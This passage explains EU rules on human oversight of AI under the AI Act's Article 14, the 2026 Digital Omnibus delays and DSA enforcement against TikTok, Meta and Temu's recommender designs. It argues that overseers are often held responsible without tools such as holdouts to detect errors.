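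The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's rules on human oversight as amended in July 2026. The supplier of a high-risk system must enable overseers to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The supplier must also help overseers remember that they may trust the system's results too readily, which the article calls automation bias.

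The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the Annex III requirements only if the supplier substantially modifies them after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

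Ordinary recommenders do not fall under Article 14. Annex III covers areas such as education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, but not the selection of news stories, products or game offers. It does include systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Another firm, ADVANT Nctm, reports that the Commission's guidelines include software that determines which users see a vacancy. Software that chose an audience for each job ad, as Facebook's did in Detroit, would therefore probably count as high-risk in the EU.

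Article 4 covers far more operators. It originally required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Digital Omnibus, they only have to take measures to support that literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. A contextual bandit learns from data and probably counts as an AI system, so a game company in the EU would have to give its marketer some support of this kind. Practice with faulty systems would be one way to provide it.

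### Enforcement against recommender design

In 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against very large platforms, took action in several cases that concerned recommenders:

- **TikTok, February.** The Commission reached a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the law. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission was concerned that endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false".
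- **Instagram and Facebook, July.** MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports a similar finding against Meta, which covered personalised recommendation algorithms as well as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. This finding was also preliminary.
- **Temu, May and October.** The Commission fined the online marketplace €200 million in May for failing to assess properly how illegal products could harm consumers, according to EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026). In October it accepted a plan under which Temu will examine whether its recommenders spread illegal goods.
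- **TikTok, November.** The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* announced that TikTok had neither adequately assessed nor reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image get more and more of them. TikTok disputes this.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam ads, explains that the company can examine the Commission's file and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. A fine can be as high as 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

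The November case involves a misread proxy metric. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission as objecting that TikTok's software treats repeated viewing of potentially harmful videos as a positive sign of interest. An operator who looked only at viewing time would judge those recommendations successful.

Temu's plan is closer to the arrangements described above because the company must use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu could do this for its recommender with a holdout, turning off personalised suggestions for some shoppers and comparing how often each group sees illegal products.

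### Responsibility without the means to see

Under a duty of human oversight, a company can hold someone responsible for a recommender's errors without giving that person the means to notice them. Meta's contracts raise the same concern because they make advertisers solely responsible for AI edits they may not know about. Even a marketer who understands automation bias can't detect a 3% loss without a holdout. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and identifies difficulties in enforcing the awareness requirement. Context could include workload, such as the hundreds of prices that Zara's managers had to set each week.

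Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to build systems that people can effectively oversee, with suitable tools for doing so. A warning about automation bias and a stop button would not be enough, because the overseer wouldn't know when to press the button. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

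This answers the objection only if regulators check whether oversight works in practice. Article 14 calls for measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", which leaves much open to interpretation. A regulator could ask for the results of a test in which overseers try to catch planted faults, using the real interface under a normal workload. If trained overseers missed seven out of ten faults, it would be unreasonable to blame the person who gave the final approval.

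The DSA avoids part of the problem by making the platform itself responsible for assessing and reducing risks, with independent audits. A platform can't meet that duty just by naming an employee as the overseer. But these rules apply only to very large services. Under the provisions described here, a game company that uses an ordinary bandit has to give its marketer little beyond support for AI literacy, so the marketer may be in charge of the bandit without a holdout, an alarm or a margin of error.
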